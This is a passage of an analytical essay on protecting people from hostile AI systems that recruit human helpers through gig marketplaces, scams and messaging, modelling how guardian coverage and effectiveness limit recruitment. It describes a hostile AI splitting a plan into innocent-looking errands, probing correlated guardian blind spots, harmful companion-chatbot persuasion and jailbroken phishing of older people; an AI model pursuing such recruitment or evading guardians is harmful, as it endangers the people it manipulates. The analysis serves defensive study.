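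A human friend who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty too. English law treats someone who encourages a crime as if they had committed it, and even slight encouragement can be enough. Krook cites *R v Gianetto*, a 1997 case in which the court gave the example of a husband who hears that another man plans to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". Sarai could not be guilty of anything because it is not a legal person.

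### Errands that look innocent

Chail's conversations would have alarmed almost any guardian, because he typed out his plan. The cheap errands on RentAHuman are much harder for a guardian to judge. Seven of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar studied came from an automated system and involved phoning a public library, confirming a fact such as its opening hours, and reporting back. They classed these as reconnaissance, and a hostile AI might well use such calls to learn when a building is empty. But a company that keeps an online directory up to date might also need the opening hours, and it would word the request in the same way. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that checking opening hours looks harmless whatever the answer is for.

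Nobody is manipulating the worker who makes that call, at least not in any way a guardian could easily see. The instructions are accurate, the pay may be real, and only the purpose is missing, which ordinary employers often leave out too. El País found an advert offering €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The advert didn't explain why, but someone did it. If people will accept a job that odd without a reason, a request to handle a parcel or make a phone call is unlikely to need a cover story.

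A marketplace also removes two of a guardian's better clues. Marta's guardian caught the parcel job by searching for the sender's business and finding nothing. If the offer had come through RentAHuman, the search would have found a real company with plenty of press coverage. Marta was also sent a message, whereas workers on a jobs site look for adverts themselves, so a guardian that screens incoming messages may not see the offer.

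Most unexplained errands are harmless, so a guardian that warned about all of them would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guardians check 10,000 offers of small jobs, 10 of which serve a hostile plan. If they flag 90% of the hostile offers and 5% of the ordinary ones, they catch nine hostile offers and raise about 500 false alarms. Workers who need the money would soon stop reading the warnings. Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that the two kinds of offer look different. If they read exactly alike, a guardian would have to flag 90% of all offers to catch 90% of the hostile ones.

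Mehta and Deshkumar's seven screening rules seem to do far better, flagging 52 of the 303 listings (17.2%) with only one false alarm. But the rules rely on crude signs, such as shared passwords, a request to continue on another messaging app, or a very large number of badly paid places. Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote them after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A single, decently paid parcel delivery might trigger none of them. Information missing from both the advert and the worker's guardian would help more, such as what else the same customer has asked other people to do. The marketplace may have that information if the customer uses one account.

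Dividing the work among several people makes each part look even more innocent. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only one to know the whole plan. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a simple case in which one worker opens accounts and another uses them, neither knowing the other exists. Criminals and some governments already divide work among strangers in this way. Even if every worker had an excellent guardian, each guardian would see only one ordinary job. Unless the guardians shared information, coverage could reach 100% and effectiveness, e, could still be close to zero for this kind of plan.

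Krook worries that when an AI tricks people into carrying out a crime, there may be nobody to convict. Normally, a person who tricks someone else into carrying out a crime is guilty of it, and the person tricked, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, is not. The workers an AI hires, whom Krook calls "taskers", didn't know they were taking part in a crime. The law doesn't recognize the AI as a legal person or as having a mind that could be guilty. Its user may have asked for something lawful, and its developer may have been unable to foresee what it would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and hiring human workers widens it, because each additional person makes it harder to trace who decided what.

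Krook would close the gap partly by holding users and taskers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. He would also make developers liable for public harm, but he rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical. Strict liability would give workers a reason to ask what a parcel is for, which few seem to do now. But it would be harsh on someone like Joel, who could be convicted for missing what a good guardian might also have missed. It would work best for risks so obvious that a guardian could catch them anyway.

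If guilt depends on what the worker knew, as Krook thinks it probably does today, a guardian's warning could change its owner's legal position. Joel had no guardian, so he could truthfully tell the police that he thought he was doing an ordinary delivery. If he had read the warning that Marta saw and taken the job anyway, a court might be less willing to treat him as innocent.

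## How much of the population would have to be protected?

Suppose a hostile AI makes the same offer to every person it can reach. This is a pessimistic assumption, but the cost of conversation wouldn't rule it out. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had ten ordinary AI models play the seller in a common delivery-fee scam. Running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, so a million would cost about $15,000, not counting accounts, phone numbers and the helpers' pay.

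Let N be the number of people the AI can reach. A person without a guardian becomes a helper with chance q, and a guardian of effectiveness e lowers that chance to q × (1 − e). If a share c of people have guardians, the average chance is (1 − c) × q + c × q × (1 − e), which simplifies to q × (1 − c × e). The expected number of helpers is therefore

N × q × (1 − c × e)

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. If N = 1,000,000 and q = 1 in 10,000, the AI can expect 100 helpers when no one has a guardian. Perfect guardians (e = 1) reduce that to 10 if they cover 90% of people, and to 1 if they cover 99%.

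An average of one helper is still a good result for an attacker who needs only one. The actual number varies by luck, and when a great many people each have a small, independent chance of helping, it follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number of helpers, the chance of getting at least k is

1 − exp(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

An attacker who needs one helper (k = 1) succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−λ). At 99% coverage, λ is 1, so the attacker succeeds 63% of the time. At 90% coverage, success is almost certain.

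Suppose the defenders want to keep the attacker's chance of success under 5%.

| Helpers needed (k) | Highest λ the defenders can allow | Coverage needed, perfect guardians | Coverage needed, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 99.95% | impossible |
| 10 | 5.4 | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 13.3 | 87% | 91% |
| 100 | 84 | 16% | 17% |

If the attacker needs one helper, the defenders can leave only about 500 of the million people unprotected. This limit doesn't grow with the population, so it would still be about 500 with 100 million people within reach.

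The low figure of 16% in the last row depends heavily on the numbers chosen. An attacker who needs 100 helpers and expects 100 has only about an even chance of success, so a small reduction in the expected number is enough to lower that chance to 5%. The 5% target also applies to a single campaign. An attacker who has an independent 5% chance every month has a 46% chance of succeeding within a year.

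### The floor under imperfect guardians

If guardians stop 95% of attempts, an attacker can still expect to recruit 5 helpers when every person has a guardian, and has a 99% chance of recruiting at least one. Only better guardians can reduce the risk further, and they would have to stop 99.95% of attempts against an attacker who needs one helper. This limit matters much less when the attacker needs 20 helpers (k = 20), because the expected 5 are far too few.

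Nobody has measured e for recruitment, but several experiments have tested defences against manipulative chatbots. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a cartoon dog that watched a chat and barked when it detected manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times. People without the dog went along with the steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who got a warning they could dismiss, a reduction of about a quarter (e ≈ 0.25). Three other versions of the dog, including one that demanded a written reply, had no significant effect on compliance.

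Other defences did better on a different measure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning before a political conversation reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% among 3,208 Americans. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested labels that identified a chatbot's manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained its hidden aim. Among 488 participants, those who saw the labels shifted their beliefs 78% less.

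If we treat these three results as values of e, full coverage would leave about 75, 52 and 22 expected helpers. Even with the best result, an attacker who needs 20 helpers would have roughly a 70% chance of getting them. But the conversion to e is loose, because the last two experiments measured how far beliefs moved on average, while a helper has to act. Weakening the persuasion might stop nearly all the people who were wavering from helping, or hardly any. Innocent-looking errands would also be harder to flag.

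A guardian that only warns also can't protect people from messages it fails to detect. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested four AI models on about 175,000 scam texts that people had posted on Reddit. The best of them, LLaMA 3.3, missed 6.9%, and GPT-5 missed 18.8%. In the example, a 6.9% miss rate leaves about 7 expected helpers even if everyone heeds the warnings. Newer models will probably miss fewer, but all four had the most trouble with "wrong number" texts, in which the sender starts a friendly conversation and waits for a reply. A recruiter might well start the same way.

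### It matters who goes without

The formula assumes that people without guardians are no easier to recruit than anyone else. Suppose instead that a tenth of the million people have a susceptibility of 5.5 in 10,000 and the rest have 0.5 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, so the AI would still recruit 100 helpers on average, but 55 of them would come from the susceptible tenth.

If that tenth has no guardians, perfect guardians for the other 90% remove only 45 helpers and leave 55, rather than the 10 predicted by the basic formula. Protecting only the susceptible tenth removes 55 and leaves 45, so in this case 10% coverage removes more helpers than 90% coverage.

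If an attacker needs 20 helpers, guardians must cover about 87% of the population when they are assigned at random. That falls to about 74% if the susceptible tenth get guardians first, and rises to about 98% if they get them last. If the attacker needs only one helper (k = 1), even the best order lets the defenders leave only about 1,000 people unprotected, all from the less susceptible group. If the unprotected people were all from the susceptible group, the limit would be about 90.

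The general correction is to subtract N × e × Cov from the basic formula, where Cov is the covariance between having a guardian and being susceptible. When susceptible people tend to lack guardians, the covariance is negative and the correction adds helpers, 45 in this example. This happens even if the attacker approaches everyone alike, whether or not they have a guardian.

### Is the population one wall or several?

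Economists have studied similar problems with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good need not be the sum of what people contribute. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this to computer systems, using city walls as an illustration. Under "total effort", the city has one wall, whose strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. Under "weakest link", the wall is only as good as its lowest point. Under "best shot", there are several walls and only the highest matters.

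An attacker who needs one helper faces something close to a weakest-link defence, though not a pure one, because most unprotected people would still turn the offer down. A plan that needs hundreds of helpers is closer to total effort, since each extra guardian slightly lowers the plan's odds of success and no one person decides the outcome. A plan that needs 20 is in between. Best shot fits cases where one person's success protects everyone, for instance if Marta reports the parcel job and the marketplace closes the sender's account.

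The size of the population has opposite effects in these cases. Varian shows that adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. Coverage that gives the attacker a 5% chance of finding a helper among a million people gives a 40% chance among ten million. But a larger population helps the defenders if the plan needs a fixed share of the population, as swinging a vote might. For a plan that needs 20 helpers per million people, the required coverage falls from 87% to 82% as the population grows from one million to ten million, because the share of people who become helpers varies less by chance in a larger population.

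One apparent advantage of weakest-link problems is that people are less tempted to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported experiments that strongly supported the theory, which predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

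This probably won't help much with guardians, because somebody filling sandbags in a flood knows that the neighbours depend on the work, while Joel has no idea that anyone depends on him. In Varian's weakest-link model, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level of protection, and nobody else has a reason to do more. Joel has little to gain, since he would be paying for a guardian that might talk him out of paid work. Marta still has a reason to keep hers, though, because it protects her from fraud.

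Varian's analysis is also relevant to Krook's proposal to hold workers strictly liable for some of the risks they take. In the weakest-link case, strict liability generally doesn't lead people to take the right amount of care, but a negligence rule can, by making them pay only if they took less care than a court thinks reasonable. Under such a rule, Joel might be liable for skipping an easy check, but not for every errand that turned out to serve a crime.

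### What if all the guardians fail at once?

The Poisson calculation treats each person's outcome as independent of everyone else's. This assumption is doubtful for guardians, because millions of them might run on the same AI model.

Suppose everyone has a guardian with e = 0.95. If the guardians fail independently, the attacker gets about 5 helpers every time. If the guardians are identical, each message gets past all of them or none. The average is still 5, but the attacker gets about 100 helpers from one message in twenty and none from the rest.

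| How guardians fail | Chance of at least 1 helper | Chance of at least 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99% | under 0.0001% |
| All together | 5% | 5% |

When k is 1, having guardians that all fail together looks like an improvement only if the attacker has a single try. With fourteen sufficiently different messages, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one past every guardian. It might also be able to buy the same guardian and find its blind spots in private, and then the defenders could learn almost nothing from the average value of e.

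Real guardians would fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

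*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) converted such correlations into an effective number of independent forecasters, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of AI agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies of one model had a ρ of 0.70, so they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would still be worth about 1.4, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ. Between different model families, ρ fell to 0.40, so ten agents were worth about 2.2. If guardians behave like these forecasters, having several brands would help, but much less than the number of brands suggests.

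*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on how one defines independence. Two unrelated models may look more alike than they are because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. This is a fair objection to some claims about how similar the models are, but it doesn't help the defenders much, because a hostile AI chooses what the guardians have to judge and would look for messages that are hard for all of them.

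People's own decisions can also shift together. If a large local employer closes, many people in the same town may suddenly be open to odd jobs. The average willingness to take such work across many towns might stay the same even as the attacker's best opportunities improve.

### A short list of people with rare access

Some plans need a person with rare access, and N may then be only a few hundred. Suppose 300 engineers can change the settings on an important system. At q = 1 in 10,000, even without guardians, the attacker expects 0.03 helpers and has a 3% chance of getting one, which is under the 5% target.

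But that value of q was meant for a single low-effort message to a stranger. With only 300 targets, an attacker can spend months on each of them and offer far more money. If this raises q to 1%, the attacker would recruit 3 helpers on average and have a 95% chance of recruiting at least one. The defenders could then leave only five engineers without a perfect guardian. If e is 0.95, the attacker still has a 14% chance of recruiting someone even when every engineer has a guardian.

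The defenders have some advantages here, because the engineers' employer knows who they are and can require them to use guardians. The employer can also require two engineers to approve each change, which raises k from 1 to 2. With the same guardians, and if the two decisions are independent, the attacker's chance of success falls from 14% to about 1%. For a small group like this, raising k may be easier than building a nearly perfect guardian.

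### Nobody has measured susceptibility

Measuring q requires knowing how many people an AI approached and how many of them helped. We can't get this from the RentAHuman data, because the views and applications for which Mehta and Deshkumar had counts came from people already looking for such work.

Figures on spying have a similar gap. City AM's *MI5 warned Whitehall China uses LinkedIn to spy on MPs* reports that suspected Chinese operatives have approached more than 20,000 people in the UK, but doesn't give the number who agreed to help. In *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, Luke de Pulford of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China says that the spies send tens of thousands of messages, and that this is worthwhile if "one or two come back". That is close to the 1 in 10,000 in the example, but he is describing what would make the effort worthwhile, and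 replying to a message falls far short of betraying secrets.

Convicted or identified spies are much rarer. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, estimates that between 1990 and 2019 a native-born American had about a 1 in 13.1 million chance per year of committing such a crime and being identified. This rate is almost certainly far too low to use for q, since most Americans have no secrets to sell and have never been approached by a foreign agent.

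The figure for fraud is much higher. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 17% of American adults said they had lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack. But many of them will have faced hundreds of attempts, so the chance that any one attempt succeeds must be much lower. The fraud and spying figures differ by a factor of about two million, and neither measures the quantity used in the formula.

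Much smaller errors in q would change the answer. With a million people in reach and perfect guardians, the coverage needed to keep the attacker's chance under 5% is:

| Susceptibility (q) | One helper needed | 20 needed | 100 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | none | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 87% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 98.7% | 91.6% |

Across this range, defending against an attacker who needs one helper always requires almost complete coverage. Defending against one who needs 20 could require anything from no guardians to guardians for nearly everyone. Researchers could narrow the range for simple errands by offering a harmless, unexplained job to a known number of people and counting how many did it. Witting helpers would be much harder to study, because researchers would have to ask people to join something those people believed was harmful.

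## Who would be left without a guardian?

Nobody can count the people who lack a guardian, because no full guardian is in wide use. The nearest products are AI assistants and the scam detection built into phones, and there is far more survey evidence about assistants. Assistant use shows who can get AI software and is willing to use it, but it is an imperfect guide to who would have a guardian. A phone maker could give one to people who have never used a chatbot, and heavy chatbot users may have nothing that checks their messages.

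A person is covered only if they can get a guardian, choose to use it and take some notice of its warnings. Different people will fail to meet each condition.

### Who can get one?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, about half of whom use chatbots. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), surveyed about 30,700 people and offered a paper form, which helps include people who are rarely online. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) gives figures for the EU. The British and EU figures cover generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content on request.

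| Place and date | What the survey counted | All | Young | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2026 | Any use of chatbots | 49% | 66% (18–29) | 23% (65 and over) |
| UK, November 2025 to March 2026 | Generative AI in the last three months | 59% | at least 75% (under 45) | 8% (85 and over) |
| EU, 2025 | Generative AI in the last three months | 33% | 64% (16–24) | 7% (65–74) |

Education also makes a large difference. In the UK, 75% of people with a degree had used generative AI, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications. Part of that gap must be due to age, since older people are less likely to have degrees. The income gap in the US is smaller, with 66% of upper-income and 41% of lower-income adults using chatbots. National wealth predicts use poorly within the EU, where use was 47% in Estonia and 20% in Italy.

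Suppose that everyone who uses AI tools had a perfect guardian and nobody else did. In the earlier example, with a million people and a susceptibility of 1 in 10,000, the defenders needed 87% coverage against an attacker who needs 20 helpers. Even Britons aged 16 to 24 would fall short, since 79% of them use AI tools, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a release from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The coverage gap would include many people who aren't usually thought of as vulnerable.

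Scam detection on phones could reach people who never chose an AI product, but some of Android's newest protections work only on recent phones or with participating banks. These limits matter most to people who have no other device. One in five British adults who are online rely on a smartphone alone, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026), which reproduces the main findings of Ofcom's yearly survey.

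Coverage would be far lower if companies put guardians only in their paid plans. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026, and about a third of them had a paid plan. If that rate holds for all the chatbot users in the Pew survey, roughly 17% of American adults have one. The same calculation gives about 24% for people around 40 and 6% for people over 65. Gwern's proposed guardian would cost many times more than an ordinary plan, so its first customers would be a small fraction of paid subscribers.

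### Who would turn it on?

Zou's survey is also some of the best evidence on whether people use the protections they already have. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether the maker of their own assistant trained its AI on those conversations. The oldest users were half as likely to know this as the youngest, though they were about as concerned.

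Zou then counted how many of five protective tools each person had used: temporary chats, deleting history, controlling the assistant's memory, using the assistant while signed out, and paying for a plan with better privacy. People who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more tools than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that people lack information more than they lack concern. That may be right, but people who enjoy exploring settings probably also learn what the company does with their data, so telling everyone else about the policy might increase tool use much less than these figures suggest.

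More surprisingly, people with lower incomes had used slightly more of the tools, even though one of the five costs money. The difference was only about 0.05 tools for each step on the income scale, and everyone in the survey already used AI. Still, the result counts against the idea that poorer people would neglect a guardian if they had one. Zou found respondents through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, so some of them may be more like Joel than the average American is.

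These tools protect privacy but do nothing against manipulation. They could even weaken a guardian, because an assistant can learn very little about what is normal for someone who deletes every conversation and uses it signed out.

People who don't use AI mostly don't want to. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked the non-users in the Pew survey for their reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about their personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how to use chatbots for 29%. Only 5% thought they were very or extremely likely to start within a year. In the EU, 64% of non-users said their main reason was that they felt no need.

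Some of this reluctance might not apply to guardians. A person with no use for a machine that drafts emails may be glad of one that stops scam calls. But worries about privacy would probably grow, because a chatbot sees only what its user types, while a guardian also has to read what other people send to the user.

### Who would listen to it?

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested whether AI help makes people better at spotting scams. The researchers showed 78 people eight conversations, four of which were scams. Thirty-six people saw only the conversations. The other 42 also saw a score for how likely each one was to be a scam and a prediction of what a scammer would say next. The researchers wrote the predictions with ChatGPT's help and set the scores by hand, knowing the right answers, so they were testing an ideal assistant. It raised accuracy from 90% to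 95%.

Most of the improvement in recognising scams came from a fake job offer, which only 64% of people recognised without help and 95% recognised with it. At least 94% recognised each of the other three scams unaided. This is bad news for defence against recruitment, since the job offer is the scam most like what Joel received, and his had fewer warning signs because nobody asked him for money.

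People under 25 did worst on the job scam, about 22 percentage points worse than those aged 25 to 44 after adjustment for education and other differences. They were also far less likely to call the AI's predictions helpful. Tan and colleagues see a troubling paradox in which the people who most need help are the least receptive to it.

The evidence for this paradox is very weak. The 22-point difference is significant only at the 10% level. The result about helpfulness is weaker still, because the paper's standard errors imply that only about one person under 25 was in the group that saw the predictions. That result also disappeared in a second experiment, in which the same pool of participants read an AI's written explanations, which didn't improve accuracy either. And someone who calls a warning unhelpful may still heed it.

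We know very little about which groups would heed a guardian. Overconfidence may matter more than age. In Ofcom's survey, 14% of online adults felt confident that they could spot scams but didn't choose a safe response when shown a scam email. Older people who already use AI don't seem especially suspicious of it. In Zou's survey, 39% of users aged 65 and over trusted AI in general, compared with 30% of those aged 25 to 34. The older group had only 72 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

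### Older people

Older people are the clearest example of a group that would be left without guardians. In the US, 77% of people aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, and 30% have never heard of them. But they make up a little under a quarter of American adults, so they are only about a third of non-users, and giving all of them guardians would still leave the other two-thirds without one.

The gap in AI use between old and young isn't closing in absolute terms. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows that between the summer of 2024 and February 2026, use rose from 12% to 23% among people over 65 and from 55% to 66% among adults under 30, so the gap stayed at 43 points. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2024.) At that pace, older people would take about six years to reach the level of today's young adults.

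Pew didn't publish non-users' reasons by age. The closest evidence of older people's reasons comes from the 6% of British adults with no internet at home, 83% of whom are 65 or over. In this group, 68% say they are not interested or feel no need, 38% find the internet too complicated, and 25% mention cost. DSIT found that 17% of people aged 65 and over don't go online and don't want to, while only 2% are offline but would like to go online. Training and cheap devices would help the 2%, but most of the others have decided to stay offline.

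That decision can be sensible. In DSIT's survey, 30% of those who stayed offline or wanted to be online more cited fear of scams or harmful content. Staying offline is a crude defence, but it stops every online scam. Doubts about the quality of AI advice are reasonable too. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 500 requests that carry special risks for an older person, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A safe answer had to point out the risk and avoid encouraging it. Seven of the models failed more than half the time. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave safe answers to 90% of the requests, and the worst, the small model GPT-4.1 mini, to 23%. The standard is strict and newer models may well do better, but the results show that an older person can have an AI assistant and still get little protection from it.

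Many older people are willing to use some kinds of AI. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 University of Michigan poll in which 55% of Americans over 50 had used chatbots or voice assistants. Many people who would never type a question to ChatGPT may be comfortable asking a smart speaker about the weather, so a voice-operated guardian might suit them.

### People on low incomes

Price is the obvious obstacle for poorer people, but many haven't yet considered it. In the Pew survey, 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. In the UK, 81% of people without home internet live in C2DE households, a market research category that covers manual workers, the unemployed and people who live on a state pension. Only a quarter of those without home internet give cost as a reason.

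Poverty also explains less of the gap than one might expect. Chatbots have free versions, yet a third of upper-income Americans don't use chatbots at all. Euronews (2026) reports that the richest households are the main users of AI tools in 22 EU countries, but that the poorest households use them most in Belgium and Slovakia. Students may partly explain this, since they are the heaviest users in all 25 countries with data and many have little money. A student who does odd jobs to pay the rent could easily be skilled with AI and also interested in Joel's parcel.

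Free software may also be worse. The weakest model in Fan and colleagues' test was small and cheap, of a kind that consumer apps often use. If richer people's guardians run on the best models and poorer people's run on small ones, coverage could look equal while effectiveness, e, was very unequal.

Disability can keep people of any age or income from using a guardian. In DSIT's survey, 59% of disabled adults said they could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults. If a guardian were complicated to set up, many of the remaining 41% of disabled adults would never start using it.

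### Isolated people

This group's size is the hardest to estimate, because none of these surveys breaks down AI use by how isolated people are. Among the British adults who were offline or wanted to be online more, 8% said they had nobody to help them, which is probably less than 1% of all adults. Many more people are lonely but online, and they may use AI a lot.

The people left without a guardian may include isolated young people with plenty of access to AI, as well as isolated older people with none. According to Pew, 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of people over 65. Young people who use chatbots this way aren't necessarily isolated, but those who are may still lack a guardian, because companion chatbots are meant to provide good company rather than protection.

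A companion chatbot can also be the source of the danger. Fan and colleagues mention a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died in 2025 after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone. A guardian on his phone would have had to argue against a chatbot he was fond of. Alerting a trusted relative is one of a guardian's better functions, but it would not work for an isolated person who has no such relative.

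### Can a hostile AI reach people who avoid AI?

One could object that much of this gap is harmless, because people who avoid AI are also hard for an AI to contact. For example, a retired farmer with no computer is missing from both the figures for chatbot use and the attacker's mailing list.

DSIT's figures can be used to check how many people the objection covers. Nearly everyone who uses generative AI is online, so subtracting the number of people who are offline from the number who don't use generative AI gives the number who are online but don't use it.

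| UK adults | No generative AI in the last three months | Offline | Online without generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 5% | 36% |
| Aged 75 to 84 | 82% | 22% | 60% |
| Aged 85 and over | 92% | 54% | 38% |

The objection therefore applies to only about one British non-user in eight. The other seven are online, and a stranger can message most of them. DSIT found that 96% of internet users had recently sent or received messages through an app such as WhatsApp without help. Ofcom found that 68% of internet users aged 75 and over use social media. The objection is much stronger for people over 85, more than half of whom are offline.

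Even people who stay offline have telephones. In DSIT's survey, 35% of those who stayed offline or wanted to be online more said they preferred to do things in person or by phone. An AI can make phone calls, as Luna did when it interviewed applicants for shop jobs in San Francisco. A landline can't run a guardian, so a person who has only a landline is reachable and unprotected if an attacker uses phone calls. Letters would also work, but each one costs money to print and post, and a reply takes days, so an attacker would probably send them only to a few chosen people.

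Hostile AI could also reach people who are offline through their relatives. Of the British adults without home internet, 42% had asked someone else to do something online for them. Most of the group said that nothing would persuade them to go online, but 45% of those people had asked for this kind of help in the past year. If a daughter handles her father's messages, an offer to him has to get past her first, and a guardian will screen it only if she has one.

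An attacker who can choose its targets has little reason to pursue the 5% of British adults who are offline, because the 36% who are online but don't use generative AI are a larger group and much easier to contact. Offline people would matter mainly if a plan needed one of them in particular, for example an 86-year-old who owns the house next to a substation and is home all day to take in parcels.

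## Are the unprotected also the easiest to recruit?

Someone who is easy to defraud isn't always useful as a helper. A fraud victim has to have money and hand it over, while a helper has to do something, often in person, and may need a bank account or a job with special access. Some crimes require both. In a gold courier scam, a caller who claims to be from the government or a tech company persuades someone that their savings are in danger, and a courier collects them in cash or gold. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers internet crimes reported by the public, lists about 725 complaints of this kind, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 each. The courier doesn't need savings, only a free afternoon, as Joel did.

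Older people would often go without guardians, and they also lose the most money to fraud. But they may not be the easiest to recruit, since the people recorded as working for criminals tend to be much younger.

### Who loses money to fraud?

In the FBI's figures for 2025, losses rise steeply with age. The last column counts sextortion, which usually means threatening to publish someone's intimate images.

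| Age | Complaints | Total losses | Loss per complaint | Sextortion complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 | 11,316 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 | 22,061 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 | 11,855 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 | 7,791 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 | 5,139 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,000 | 6,121 |

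The oldest group filed the most complaints, but it also spans several decades of age. The size of its losses is more striking, though this is probably largely due to wealth, since a retired couple can lose a pension pot that most students don't have.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reports in *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) that people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money in 2024, after adjustment for population. Those who did lose money lost more, with a median loss of $900, or $1,650 for people aged 80 and over. About 74% of older people's reports mentioned no loss. Older people may be better at avoiding scams, or they may be more willing to report the ones that failed. Reports to the authorities can't show which, because only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. Americans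 reported a record $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC in 2025, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, says that older people still bear the greatest financial burden.

A survey can reach victims who never complained. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) studied Britons whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money. These victims were more likely than other adults to be young, male and living in a city. Most had lost less than £200, often on something they were trying to buy. The survey was online, so it left out people who never use the internet, but its results fit the American ones.

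Older people therefore don't seem easier to defraud in general, and who falls for a fraud depends a lot on the story the fraudster tells. In the FTC's data, older people were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to fake tech support, nearly three times as likely to lose it to a fake prize, and 36% more likely to lose it to someone posing as a government official. They were much less likely to report losing money to a job scam. This matches the small experiment in which people under 25 did worst at recognising a fake job offer. A recruiter who offers paid errands would probably do better with younger people, and one who poses as an official with older people.

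Fraudsters who impersonate banks often direct older victims to go out and deposit cash in a Bitcoin machine to keep it "safe". FTC staff also heard from older people who obeyed because the caller threatened them with legal action. Someone who would do this for a fake official might also run a different errand for one. But a guardian would have a good chance of stopping it, because a claim to be from a bank or government agency is fairly easy to check.

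### Clicking a link is a long way from running an errand

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. With so few volunteers, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

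The paper describes these people as "compromised", although the link only led to a page that explained the study. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also had no younger comparison group. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), AI-written emails had a click rate of 54%. But an AI had tailored those emails using information about each recipient, so the difference is very weak evidence about the effect of age.

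A click takes a second and seems harmless. If we used 11% as the value of susceptibility, q, an attacker who contacted a million people could expect 110,000 helpers, which is not believable for any errand that takes an afternoon.

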